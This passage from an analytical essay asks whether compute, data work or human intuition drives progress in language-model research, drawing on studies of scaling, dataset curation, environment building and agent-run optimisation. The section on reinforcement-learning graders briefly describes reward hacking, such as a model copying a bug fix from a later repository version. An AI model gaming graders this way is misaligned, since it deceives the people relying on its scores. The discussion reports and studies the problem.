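They then trained both designs at a range of sizes. An LSTM reads text in order and passes a running memory from each token to the next, while a Transformer can look back at any earlier token directly. After subtracting the loss that no model can avoid, they fitted these curves, where C is the training compute:

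Transformer loss = 86.2 ÷ C^0.093

LSTM loss = 39.7 ÷ C^0.067

The Transformer's exponent is larger than the LSTM's, so its loss falls faster as compute grows. Setting the two losses equal shows that an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^1.39 to match a Transformer trained with compute C. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows as C^0.39, or about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. Gundlach and colleagues measured an advantage of 7.9-fold at one loss and 29-fold at a lower one. Extrapolating to the compute available in 2017, when the Transformer appeared, gives about 77-fold. Replacing four of the Transformer's components with older ones, however, hardly changed its exponent.

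Correcting a mistake about how to allocate compute also produced a gain that grew with scale. In 2020, an influential paper by Kaplan and colleagues advised companies to use most of any extra compute for more parameters. In 2022, a team at DeepMind found that parameters and training tokens should grow at the same rate, and trained a model called Chinchilla to show it. The two approaches give similar results in smaller runs, but the results diverge in very large ones.

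By 2023, notable models used about 1.3 × 10²² operations. At that scale, Gundlach and colleagues attribute a 352-fold efficiency gain to the Transformer, 3.7-fold to the Chinchilla correction and 2.6-fold to everything else they counted. The combined gain is about 3,360-fold, and the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. Their laboratory, MIT FutureTech, gave a figure of 91% when it announced the first version of the paper, which extrapolated to the larger compute budgets of 2025.

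The total is very uncertain because it is extrapolated from small experiments across about five orders of magnitude. If the true gap between the two exponents is 25% wider or narrower, and the curves still match the experiments at 10¹⁶ operations, the total could be anywhere from 485-fold to nearly 36,000-fold. The two large innovations still dominate in either case.

The list of innovations is also incomplete. Gundlach and colleagues tested about half a dozen. Critics have named many more, though several of those appeared after the period the study covered. Based on earlier work, Gundlach and colleagues counted mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each token, as a fixed twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two other papers that put this gain at 7-fold and 20-fold and found that it grows with compute. That would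 make the dependence on scale stronger.

They didn't test datasets, but judged from published comparisons that most older web datasets are within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, well below Patel and Han's 12-fold gain. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because they cover different years and use different measures. A dataset can improve a model's score on test questions more than its loss on ordinary text. Their reconstruction is also a factor of 6.5 below the 22,000-fold estimate, and better data could explain part of that gap.

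### Why a small experiment can misjudge an idea

If an idea's benefit grows with compute, a researcher with a small budget may drop it after seeing only a modest gain. A recent example is Allen-Zhu's Canon layers, an architectural change that gives each token a direct connection to the three before it. In carefully tuned models with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, the benefit was generally too small to see. With 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, a Transformer with Canon layers needed about 30% fewer tokens to match the ordinary Transformer's best score on a test of general knowledge.

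Small experiments can also make an idea look better than it is. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten optimisers, all carefully tuned, and found that the best trained models 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at 100 million parameters but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Earlier papers had claimed that some alternatives were 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, but some of that advantage came from comparing them with poorly tuned competitors.

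The best choice of data changes with scale in the same way. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports on more than 500 training runs with different degrees of filtering. Models trained with 10²⁰ operations did best on the top 3% of the available text, while those trained with 10²³ did best on about the top 30%.

Mohri and colleagues compared five filters with no filter by training models repeatedly on a sample of 670 million tokens of web text. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did worse when trained on unfiltered text than on any of the four largest filtered sets, however long it trained. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better when trained on the unfiltered text than on any filtered version. They also learned something from documents whose words were in random order, perhaps because related words still appeared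 together.

Hugging Face's rule is that a change can be ruled out for a large model if it hurts a small one. That rule would have been wrong here, but it is still sensible for now. Mohri and colleagues project that, for the whole web, unfiltered text would overtake a standard filtered dataset only at around 10³⁰ operations, roughly 2,000 times the largest current training runs.

One remedy is to test an idea at several sizes and see whether its advantage grows or shrinks, as Reflection did for Beam. This works only if the trend continues beyond the largest test, and large tests are expensive. Each of Allen-Zhu's 8-billion-parameter runs cost about $100,000. Another remedy is to design a more revealing small test. Allen-Zhu first saw the value of Canon layers in models with fewer than 100 million parameters, using artificial text that isolates skills such as reasoning in several steps. Those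 runs cost 100 to 1,000 times less than even a small run on ordinary text, but someone had to work out which skills to isolate.

Compute and research taste can partly substitute for each other. Forethought argues that large budgets make good ideas easier to recognize. If nobody had invented the Transformer until now, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM by a wide margin at today's scale. A researcher with a tiny budget would need much better judgement to see its potential.

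### Why a large gain from data doesn't make intuition the bottleneck

An input can contribute a lot to progress without being scarce. Data may have helped models a great deal because it was easy to improve. Larger crawls, for instance, gave companies far more pages to choose from than the Reddit links behind OpenWebText. Running a crawler at that scale and extracting clean text from billions of pages are mostly engineering.

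Choosing among the pages has also become more mechanical. According to *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, researchers usually rely on intuition about what good text looks like, then adjust their filters after seeing test scores. The study instead ranked each document by its similarity to sample questions from benchmarks, using a classifier that needs little compute to apply the ranking to the whole collection. The resulting models reached the same scores with less than half the compute needed by models trained on a leading filtered dataset, and about a fifth of that needed with unfiltered text.

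This process still requires judgement, because somebody has to choose the benchmarks. Models trained on text similar to the standard tests did best on those tests but lost some broader ability. When the researchers aimed at 39 different benchmarks instead, the models still matched or beat the alternatives on the standard ones, so the choice of benchmarks may not need to be very precise.

Better models have also improved the data. Part of Nemotron-CC's quality comes from using language models to rewrite web pages, so that a model is trained on the same facts in several forms. Researchers had to think of this method, but producing more text with it mainly took compute. Each new generation of models can also write better training text for the next.

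Ryan Greenblatt drew a similar lesson from Patel and Han's result. Many past improvements in data look to him like ones that automated researchers could find by trying alternatives and measuring the effect. If so, a large contribution from data is a reason to expect automation to help. But the history of successful datasets leaves out failed attempts, so we can't tell from it how much work good judgement saved by avoiding them.

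Decompositions can also hide engineering progress. FLOP utilisation in well-documented large runs has stayed mostly between about 30% and 55% since 2019, even as clusters grew from a few chips to tens of thousands. Bigger clusters lose more time to communication, and engineers have to keep finding ways to recover it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), the essay that prompted the forum reply about Gopher, notes that this work looks like no progress from outside. The company's utilisation stays the same while its compute goes up, so decompositions attribute the gain to compute.

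Comparing training costs captures engineers' work on using chips better, which a count of operations would miss entirely. The same essay compares GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, with nanochat, a small open model that matches it on a set of tests and costs $73, or about 600 times less. The essay suggests that cheaper hardware reduced the cost by a factor of 6, better learning algorithms by 5, better use of the chips by 2.5 and better data by 8. These are guesses that multiply to the right total, and no experiment supports the factor for data.

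Of the possible bottlenecks in this record, the evidence is strongest for compute, because the same ideas could have brought far less benefit without larger training runs. Using the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures, Forethought calculates that efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 as training runs grew. Had compute stayed at 10¹⁸ operations, efficiency would have risen only 155-fold, with almost all of that gain coming from the Transformer.

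That conclusion is firmest for the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. More recently, much of the improvement has come from reinforcement learning and from models that reason at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models gained as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have from a tenfold increase in training compute. Companies have published too little about the compute used in this later training for anyone to measure a reliable trend, let alone separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better practice problems. Epoch AI also notes that models improved in the year before its 2026 analysis without much growth in training compute. It thinks better data explains this more easily than innovations that depend on scale.

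## How data work is done, and which of its steps can be scored

The argument that intuition limits machine-learning research rests largely on data work. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the openly published Tülu 3 models, makes this argument in *State of play of AI progress*, a 2025 essay in his newsletter, Interconnects. He argues that research could become many times faster only if compute efficiency and implementation were its only limits. He thinks research relies far more on "poking around the data, building intuitions" and launching big training runs on a feeling.

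Greenblatt, by contrast, thinks agents could have found many of the past improvements in data by trying changes and measuring the results. But if people read the data and noticed things that no score had shown them, agents would have to be good at noticing such things too.

Companies rarely publish their methods, but two teams have described theirs in detail. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) explains how Hugging Face made FineWeb, a collection of 15 trillion tokens of English web text. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a contest in which everyone starts from the same raw text and uses the same training code, so that only the choice of data affects the result. The DataComp-LM team ran 416 experiments to set a baseline for entrants to beat.

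### From web pages to training text

Both teams started with Common Crawl, a public archive that has collected web pages since 2007. For each step, the table separates what could be settled with a test score from what somebody had to decide.

| Step | What a score can settle | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting text from pages | Which tool's output trains the better model | Which tools to try, and how much speed matters |
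| Filtering by rules | Whether a rule raises test scores | What to count on a page, and how much text to give up |
| Removing duplicates | Whether removal helps at the size tested | What counts as a copy, and which pages to compare |
| Scoring by classifier | The best cut-off | What good text looks like |
| Mixing sources | The best proportions of the sources at hand | Which sources to collect |
| Comparing versions | Which version wins | Which tests to use, and how large a model to train |

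Raw web pages are full of menus and other clutter, and much of it remains in the plain-text version that Common Crawl supplies. The FineWeb team inspected the output of several extraction tools, chose one that left less clutter, and confirmed with training runs that it gave better models. Li and colleagues measured the difference on CORE, an average over 22 tests scaled so that 0 is guessing and 100 is a perfect score. Models trained on text from two dedicated extraction tools scored 24.5 and 24.1, against 20.7 for Common Crawl's version. Li and colleagues adopted the tool with the slightly lower score because it ran eight times as fast.

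Rules then remove pages that are in the wrong language, repeat themselves or come from blocked sites. One rule from C4, an older web dataset, drops every line that doesn't end in a punctuation mark. It improved scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the likeliest continuation of an everyday scene, more than any other C4 rule, but it removed about 30% of all tokens. Penedo and colleagues left out this rule and used the others, which together removed about 7% of tokens. Their test runs couldn't show whether the gain was worth the lost text, because a short run uses only a small part of the text and doesn't benefit from having more.

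For a later step, the team used Meta's Llama 3 model to grade 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They trained a small classifier to imitate the grades and ran it over all of FineWeb, which took 6,000 hours on H100 chips. The team had to decide to look for educational value in the first place. They also foresaw that the model would favour highly technical pages, so they wrote the prompt to focus on what would suit schoolchildren. They then chose the cut-off partly by test scores. Keeping pages graded 3 or higher raised scores on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%.

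Many teams also mix in Wikipedia, books and scientific papers, which look better than web pages. In Li and colleagues' trials, whether such sources helped depended on how good the rest of the text already was. Adding them raised the CORE score of a model trained on C4 by 2.2 points but lowered the score of a model trained on the researchers' own best dataset by 1.2 points.

At these steps, small training runs predict the results of larger ones fairly well. Li and colleagues trained models of several sizes to rank ten ways of curating data. Scores at 412 million parameters (26 chip-hours per run) had a correlation of 0.84 with scores at 7 billion (3,700 chip-hours). At 1.4 billion parameters (240 chip-hours), the correlation was 0.96. The smallest runs are therefore good enough for discarding a bad method, but probably not for choosing between two that perform similarly.

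### The deduplication trials of FineWeb

The web contains many copies of the same text, and removing them usually helps. FineWeb's method for finding near-copies, MinHash, breaks each document into overlapping runs of five words and reduces these to 112 numbers. If two documents share a fraction s of their runs, each number matches with probability s. The software puts the numbers into 14 groups of 8 and treats the documents as copies if every number in at least one group matches, so

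chance of a match = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

Documents that share 50% of their runs match about 5% of the time. Those that share 75% match 77% of the time, and those that share 85% match nearly 99% of the time.

The team first removed duplicates across all 96 snapshots, working from the newest to the oldest and deleting any page that resembled one they had already kept. This removed up to 90% of the text in the oldest snapshots and left 4 trillion tokens. A model trained on 350 billion of those tokens did barely better than one trained on text with all its duplicates, and far worse than one trained on RefinedWeb, a rival dataset. The team had expected a clear improvement.

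To find out why, Penedo and colleagues took a snapshot from late 2013 and trained one model on the 31 billion tokens they had kept and another on text they had discarded. They first removed duplicates within the discarded text, which left 171 billion tokens. The discarded text produced the better model. When they read samples from both sets, they found more advertisements, more incoherent lists of keywords and worse formatting in the kept text. A plausible explanation is that decent pages stay online or get copied, so they reappear in later snapshots, while much of what appears only once is junk.

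The team then removed copies within each snapshot separately. This left 20 trillion tokens, and the resulting model matched RefinedWeb. They suspect that most of the benefit comes from removing text with hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing text with only a few copies does harm. They also tried several milder ways of removing copies across snapshots, such as keeping one page per web address, but all made the models worse.

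The order of events matters for the argument about intuition. The team knew from a disappointing score that something was wrong, but not what. Somebody then thought of training a model on the rejected text, an idea that had not come from any score. The team read the text last, and what they found agreed with the training runs. Reading a few hundred pages of kept text at the start might have revealed the problem with much less compute, but everyone expected deduplication to help.

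The failed attempt also helped the FineWeb team design filters later. Designers of earlier filters had mostly found their rules by looking through data. The FineWeb team instead measured more than 50 properties of the good and bad versions of the 2013 snapshot and looked for those that differed between the two. The team derived 16 candidate rules this way and used training runs to narrow them to three. One removes documents in which 12% or fewer of the lines end in punctuation. It deletes about a third as much text as the C4 rule the team had rejected.

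Small test runs would have missed the problem. Suppose 100 snapshots all contain the same 200 billion tokens. In a random sample of 1 billion tokens, almost every document would appear only once, although the full collection has 100 copies of each. In a sample of 1 trillion tokens, most would appear several times. The team used 28 billion tokens for each run that tested filters but 350 billion for each run that tested deduplication, so each deduplication run took about 12 times as much compute. In total, the team trained more than 70 models, using roughly 80,000 chip-hours.

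Their conclusion didn't become a general rule. *FineWeb2* (2025), which extends the pipeline to other languages, went back to removing copies across all snapshots of a language. It also recorded how many copies each document had and used the counts to decide which documents to repeat in training. This helped even in languages where removing copies did little by itself. Li and colleagues found that MinHash would still delete 85% of the documents in their best dataset, yet the duplicates didn't seem to do harm.

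### Whether people can recognise useful training text

Li and colleagues also asked 16 graduate students and professors of AI to label 499 documents as good or bad for training a language model, with three people labelling each document. Pairs of labellers agreed 71% of the time, compared with 50% expected from coin flips. The researchers then measured how closely various automatic filters matched the majority label, and compared this with the quality of the models trained on each filter's output.

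There was no useful relationship between how closely a filter matched human opinion and the CORE score it led to. The filter closest to human opinion used a language model to judge whether each document would be helpful. Given a good and a bad document, it ranked the good one higher about 82% of the time, and it led to a CORE score of about 28.5. Several simple classifiers based on words and word pairs led to scores above 31. Of these simple classifiers, the ones with the highest and lowest CORE scores matched human opinion about equally well, at 73%.

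Li and colleagues suspect that people who choose documents one at a time end up with a collection that lacks variety. An essay on trade may be worth including, but the thousandth similar essay adds little, and a reader can't tell that without knowing what else is in the collection.

This is strong evidence against trusting experts to grade single documents. It is less relevant to the kind of intuition Lambert has in mind, which concerns what a whole dataset is missing or why a model behaves oddly. Also, nobody trained a model on text the 16 people had picked, and the filter that agreed with them still did slightly better than no such filter, at 28.6 against 27.5.

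People's ideas about kinds of text were more valuable, provided they tested them. A classifier needs examples of good text to imitate. The usual choices, Wikipedia and pages that Reddit users had linked to, led to CORE scores of 35.7 and 34.7 in larger models. Li and colleagues tried a new mixture of answers to instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply, which led to a score of 41.0. Someone had to think of that mixture, but Wikipedia was also a sensible idea, and only the training runs showed which worked better.

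### Agents that choose and clean pretraining text

If people mostly propose candidates and use training runs to choose among them, an agent could do both. In *AutoData*, Meng, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had agents select text from ClimbMix, a 400-billion-token dataset that Nvidia had already filtered and mixed. An agent wrote a program to pick 2.6% of the documents, using properties such as length, repetitiveness and topic. The researchers trained a 125-million-parameter model four times on a sample of the chosen text, and the agent used the average result to revise its program. Each run took ten minutes on one H100, so a 200-step search with four runs per step used about 133 chip-hours.

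The best program lowered the small model's loss by 0.1% compared with picking documents at random. At each size up to 897 million parameters, at least one of the agents' programs kept a tiny lead, but none did at 1.3 billion. CORE scores were higher at most sizes, but the differences were not statistically significant.

Three methods designed by people did worse than random picking on loss at every size. ClimbMix was already well filtered, so they had little to remove. The measure may also have been unfair to them, because Meng and colleagues calculated the loss on other text from ClimbMix, which a random sample resembles by construction. A method that favours one kind of text will score worse on this measure even if it makes the model more capable. The choice of collection mattered far more than anything the agents found within it. Switching from FineWeb's educational subset to ClimbMix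 cuts the time needed to train a GPT-2-class model by 27%.

Cleaning text is harder to score than selecting it, because the benefit may not show until a model has trained on hundreds of billions of tokens. In *Data Darwinism Part II*, Mi, Shan and colleagues (2026) used language models to write cleaning instructions for eight categories of academic web text, with 30 rounds per category. Their final comparisons used models with 3 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens. Training one such model takes over 6,000 chip-hours at 40% utilisation, so scoring even one set of instructions per category in each round this way would have taken about 1.5 million chip-hours.

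The researchers used a language model as a judge instead. In each round, one model read 100 documents and listed their problems, a second wrote cleaning instructions, a third applied them to 500 documents, and a fourth graded 50 of the results from 1 to 10. Cleaning with the highest-graded instructions reduced 672 billion tokens to 504 billion. Models trained on the cleaned text averaged 44.1 over 18 tests, compared with 40.2 for the uncleaned text and 41.2 for text cleaned with lower-graded instructions. The higher-graded instructions were therefore better in the one case the researchers checked.

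Four multiple-choice tests of knowledge account for 3.5 points of the 4-point gain in the average score. The model trained on uncleaned text scored close to guessing on all four, so part of the gain may come from learning how to answer such questions. Scores on HellaSwag fell by 3 points, probably because cleaning removed informal language. A judge that grades one document at a time can't detect that loss across a collection, just as the 16 experts couldn't judge variety.

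The new dataset also beat Li and colleagues' dataset, which averaged 42.4, but Mi and colleagues warn that comparing academic text with general web text may be unfair. They considered replacing the judge with short training runs, but they had seen two datasets swap ranks as training went on, so a short run could also pick the wrong one.

### Choosing examples after pretraining

After pretraining, companies train a model further on much smaller sets of examples that show it how to follow instructions, write code or use tools. Nathan Lambert writes in Interconnects that AI companies treat popular benchmarks as goals for this training. They can't train on the test questions themselves, but they pay thousands to millions of dollars for new examples that look practically identical. Scores then rise quickly, which Lambert thinks makes progress look more general than it is. This work is easy to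 score because it targets a benchmark, but that also makes the score weak evidence of how well the model does tasks that nobody bought examples for.

Kang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, tested how well agents choose training examples. Each agent had ten rounds to pick 10,000 examples out of 665,000 to train a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. The training method was fixed, and the agent saw the model's scores on eight tests after every round.

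| Method | Examples used | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0 | 28.8 |
| Random choice, best of ten runs | 10,000 | 32.5 |
| ICONS, a published method | 10,000 | 33.3 |
| LESS, a published method | 10,000 | 33.6 |
| Agent using Claude Opus 4.7 | 10,000 | 33.7 |
| Same agent, made to adapt published methods | 10,000 | 34.0 |
| Everything | 665,000 | 37.1 |

The agents were reliable at engineering, crashing fewer than 10 times in more than 500 rounds, not counting outside faults. The best agent matched LESS, whose selection takes about as much computation as ten rounds of the agent's search. The agent's small lead over ICONS may be partly luck, because it kept the best of ten attempts as measured by the same tests that determined its final score.

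Most of the agents' changes adjusted only how many examples came from each source. Giving an agent a list of other strategies or a set of papers didn't improve its best result. Results improved when Kang and colleagues required the agent to adapt a published method in every round. One session under this rule chose examples that were difficult for the model, then removed the most difficult ones as probable noise. It reached 34.9, higher than ICONS achieved with ten times as many examples, but another session under the same rule reached only 32.6.

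Another version required the agent to state a hypothesis and cite evidence before every change. By the researchers' criteria, 91% of its steps were well grounded, compared with 57% for the agent left to itself, but its average score fell to 32.9. It tried new kinds of strategy slightly more often than the agent left to itself, so a narrower search doesn't explain the drop. Giving better reasons for each change didn't produce better data, at least over ten rounds.

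### Writing tasks and graders for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, environments such as code repositories or copies of websites take the place of a dataset. Each task has a grader that scores the model's attempts. For a 2026 newsletter post from Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and at start-ups that build environments.

Prices give a rough idea of the labour involved. A task usually costs $200 to $2,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack. One start-up estimates that a company spends about $2,400 on compute for each task during training, so a bad task can waste more than its purchase price.

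A task's difficulty is easier to measure than its other properties, because it can be scored by how often a model succeeds. The training method compares several attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing if they all succeed or all fail. Several interviewees wanted models to succeed at least 2% to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. At a 2% success rate, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is 73%. Once a model succeeds about 70% of the time, a company may drop the task for harder ones.

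Graders are harder to check. The interviewees' main worry was reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. For instance, a model asked to fix a bug may find the fix in a later version of the same repository. One founder said making a grader robust takes many iterations, and several people said quality control was the main obstacle to producing more tasks.

Interviewees said that writing good tasks takes knowledge of the field and long experience with current models more than skill in machine learning. The judgement involved therefore isn't quite research taste. One interviewee thought that a heavy user of coding agents might know better than an AI researcher what models can almost do.

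### Agents that build environments

Agents can build environments very cheaply when there is something to compare the result with. *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments* (2026) describes agents that rewrote existing environments to make them faster. The agents could test every component, then run the old and new versions side by side for 100 episodes. Rewriting the game Pong cost $0.05, and a simulation of a running robot cost $3.26.

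New environments can't be checked against an original. *AutoEnv* (2025) reports that simple worlds with their own rules and levels cost about $4 each to make. Of the worlds that a language model designed alone, 60% passed all the automatic checks. This rose to 80% when people reviewed and revised the initial themes, mainly because fewer worlds had contradictory rules.

Faults in generated training tasks can be hard to see. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) used language models to generate websites for agents to practise on, and found that only 48.6% of the tasks could be completed. Simple automatic rules caught structural errors but missed faults that blocked a task halfway through. Agents trained on the unchecked sites learned little, because faults in the sites caused many of their failures. Agents trained on verified sites did better.

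Grading is also cheap, but the cheapest graders aren't the best. *Agent World Model* (2026) compares three ways to score an agent's work in generated environments. A language model that only read the record of what the agent did was the weakest judge overall. Code that checked the database's final state usually did better, but it marked correct work as wrong when the environment itself had faults. Giving the results of the code checks to a language model worked best. On one test of tool use, a model with 4 billion parameters scored 51.9 after training with the language model grader alone, 55.7 with the code checks alone and 64.5 with the two combined. The combined grader cost about $1.80 per training step of up to 1,024 attempts.

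More recent systems reuse parts to make environments in bulk. *CrossEnv* (2026) describes 100 linked environments that produced 51,566 candidate tasks, using about 4,000 tokens of model input and output per task. That token count leaves out writing the tasks and rejecting the bad ones, the steps that gave Barber and Denain's interviewees the most trouble. The researchers checked a sample of 100 finished tasks, and all of the reference solutions worked.

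A model may learn nothing from a task that works, so the decisive test is to train on it. *LegoEnv* (2026) did this and found that training on its environments beat training on those of four public systems at the same budget. Using the graders for reinforcement learning then improved a 27-billion-parameter model by another 7.2%. This test is practical for a whole collection of environments, but running it for every task would take far more resources than creating the task.

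### Reading transcripts to find out why a model fails

When a model scores zero on every attempt at a task, the task may be too hard or impossible, or the grader may be wrong. Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested having another person attempt the task without seeing the solution, and some companies want tools that let researchers inspect and edit a model's attempts. Reading the transcript, the step-by-step record of an attempt, can show whether the model misunderstood the instructions, lacked a skill or ran into a broken button, and therefore what new training data is needed, if any.

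The closest test of whether agents can do this is an extension of the image-question experiment. Kang and colleagues required an agent to read the model's wrong answers, name a type of failure, find related training examples and have another model rewrite them. After 20 rounds the score reached 34.7, against 32.6 for rewriting by a fixed template. But they did not test an agent that rewrote examples without reading the failures, so the gain may not come from the diagnosis. The score also depended on which model did the rewriting. After ten rounds, the same procedure scored 34.1 with one model and 32.8 with another.

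Lambert's example of a discovery that needed luck comes from Tülu 3. His team added a small set of synthetic examples to teach the model to follow instructions, and its mathematics and reasoning also improved. He doesn't think anyone could have found this by optimizing for a score. But the improvement showed up in scores, so an agent that tested every new dataset on a broad range of tasks could have found it. It would need enough compute to run the tests and a reason to try that dataset.

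## What AI agents achieve when the goal is a fixed score

Once somebody has decided how to measure success, an agent can try hundreds of changes and keep whatever improves the score. Plenty of research already has such a measure, like the time per training step or the loss after five minutes of training. Agents have become very good at this work, although their largest gains are on code that nobody had tuned much.

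### Chip routines and training speed

A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a chip, such as multiplying two matrices. Kernels are easy to score because an agent can run the old and new versions on the same inputs, check that the outputs match and compare their running times.

METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) was an early test of this skill. It used a modified version of KernelBench, a set of tasks where the goal is to make model code run faster. In the original KernelBench results, the average speed-up was only 1.05 times, even taking the best attempt by any of several models. METR reached 1.81 times with the same models by letting agents make up to 300 attempts at each task and build on earlier ones. METR estimated that paying a model to optimise a program was worthwhile if the program would otherwise run for more than 27 hours on one H100 chip.

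The starting programs were plain library code that nobody had optimised, and each ran on a single chip. None of the tasks involved training. METR's agents failed to adapt FlashAttention 2, a kernel written by leading experts, to new constraints.

More recent systems have improved kernels that experts had already tuned. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) lists two examples. Google reported in June 2025 that its AlphaEvolve agent had sped up an important kernel for training its Gemini models by 23%. In January 2026, a system called TTT-Discover beat the best human versions of a kernel used in AlphaFold, Google's protein-structure model, by more than 15%. The engineers who set that task said the approach resembled the best human ones, "but executed better".

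Gains of this size on tuned code are more impressive than an 81% gain on untuned code, but they affect only part of a training run. If a kernel takes a tenth of the training time, making it 23% faster shortens training by just under 2%.

Agents can also tune a whole training run. The agent in *ATTUNE* (2026) suggests what is slowing it down, changes one setting, times the run and tries again. Separate software rejects any setting that would change the training objective, since a run can easily go faster by training the model to do something different.

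Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that the company runs on every model it releases. The model gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3× in May 2025, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview was reaching about 52×. Anthropic says a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4×.

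Every model started from the same code, so the rise from 3 to 52 shows rapid improvement. But the 52 also depends on how slow that code was. If the gain came only from better use of the chip, the starting code used less than 2% of the chip's peak performance. Anthropic warns against reading the number as a speed-up of real training. The comparison with people covers only a day's work, so it doesn't show what an expert could achieve in a month.

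### Karpathy's autoresearch loop

Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, published autoresearch in March 2026. In this system, an agent edits the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, looks at the loss and decides what to change next. The loss is measured in bits per byte, so it can be compared between models that split text into tokens differently. The code is 630 lines long.

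The task instructions, reproduced in *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), let the agent change the model's architecture, optimiser and almost everything else about training, but forbid changes to the data and the evaluation.

Karpathy's agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and found about 20 useful changes. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the same changes made a somewhat larger model train 11% faster. *Auto-research* (adlrocha) reports that the time to match GPT-2 fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Karpathy had already spent months tuning this code by hand. One thing he had missed was that a group of parameters had no regularisation, the mild pressure towards small values that often helps a model generalise.

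Most of the other changes adjusted constants. Cunningham and Shetty note that some even altered the random seed, which sets the parameters' starting values. A lucky seed improves the score of one run, but researchers learn nothing from it.

Karpathy concluded that agents can optimise any measure that is "reasonably efficient to evaluate". He argues in The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research* that researchers at the big companies trust their intuition too much and should remove themselves from the process wherever an objective measure exists. He also thinks models are worse at anything that "feels softer".

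Some critics replied that Karpathy had reinvented AutoML, an older family of methods that search automatically for good training settings. He answered that those methods were far weaker because they couldn't write arbitrary code or learn from reading. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on his own task. Each method had 24 hours of training time on one chip, and the researchers repeated every search three times.

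| Search method | What it could change | Average best loss (bits per byte) |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting code) | Nothing | 0.991 |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| Agent using Qwen3.5-27B | Any of the code | 0.9814 |
| Agent using Claude Opus 4.6 | Any of the code | 0.9770 |
| TPE, a classical method | 14 settings | 0.9768 |
| Centaur with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 |

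TPE records which settings have worked and tries similar ones. It uses no knowledge of language models, yet it did as well as the agent using Opus 4.6. The gap between them is much smaller than the variation between repeated runs. However, people first had to choose a sensible range for each setting.

Many of the methods that relied on a language model alone did poorly at keeping track of earlier results. Two of them ran out of memory in 48% and 61% of trials, compared with 56% for random search, even though they had access to every earlier failure. Centaur avoids this problem by combining a classical method, which tracks the results, with a language model that proposes the settings in 30% of trials. It did best, so the language model's knowledge was useful when the classical method tracked the results.

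Much of the improvement available on this task therefore needed only trial and error. But a classical search over 14 settings could not have revealed the missing regularisation, because regularisation was not one of the settings.

### The NanoGPT records

The NanoGPT speedrun is a longer record of what people and agents contribute to the same problem. It is a public contest to train a small version of GPT-2 to a set loss as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Contestants can change the model and the training method. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

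METR classified the records with help from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. A typical shallow change lowered one constant from 30 to 15. Moderate changes required some expertise, for example to adapt a known technique so that it varied during training. Shallow and moderate changes together made training about 21 times faster, and deeper ideas account for the remaining factor of only about 1.5.

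METR also classified the ideas by origin. Ideas imported directly from papers or software libraries gave a 6.7-fold speed-up, adapted ideas 3.0-fold, and ideas invented for the contest 1.6-fold. These factors multiply to roughly the total speed-up, so progress can be divided by counting doublings. A little over half the doublings came from imported ideas and about a seventh from invented ones.

An imported idea can take a contestant little effort because someone else did the hard part. One record gained 30% by adopting FlexAttention, a sophisticated library for computing attention. The contest's score also understates the value of some inventions. The Muon optimiser, invented for the speedrun, cut the training time by 21%, and companies have since used it to train far larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Other tricks that work on models this small may not help large ones at all.

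Inventions have become more common as fewer ready-made ideas are left to import. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, while a third of the later records were inventions. METR roughly estimates, based on a language model's reading of the code, that an invented idea takes about eight times as much work as an imported one for each 1% of speed-up.

Four records from late 2025 and early 2026 credit an AI agent alongside a person:

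- Hiverge's agent improved how the chips share work and adjusted connections between layers, for a gain of about 1.2%.
- Locus, from Intology, merged operations in the loss calculation into one kernel, for about 0.9%.
- Aster, from Aster Lab, improved how a kernel reads memory.
- Station, from Dualverse AI, raised the minimum learning rate and started training on shorter sequences.

Station also found that the compiled code was ignoring a setting called window_size. People had missed this for months, probably because the code ran without an error. One of Owen's interviewees considered silent bugs like this more harmful than crashes, and agents can find at least some of them when there is a score to improve.

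METR rated none of the four records as deep. But they look much like other recent records, so four examples can't show that agents have shallower ideas than people. The teams didn't say how much their agents spent, how many attempts failed or how much guidance people gave.

### The apple-picking model

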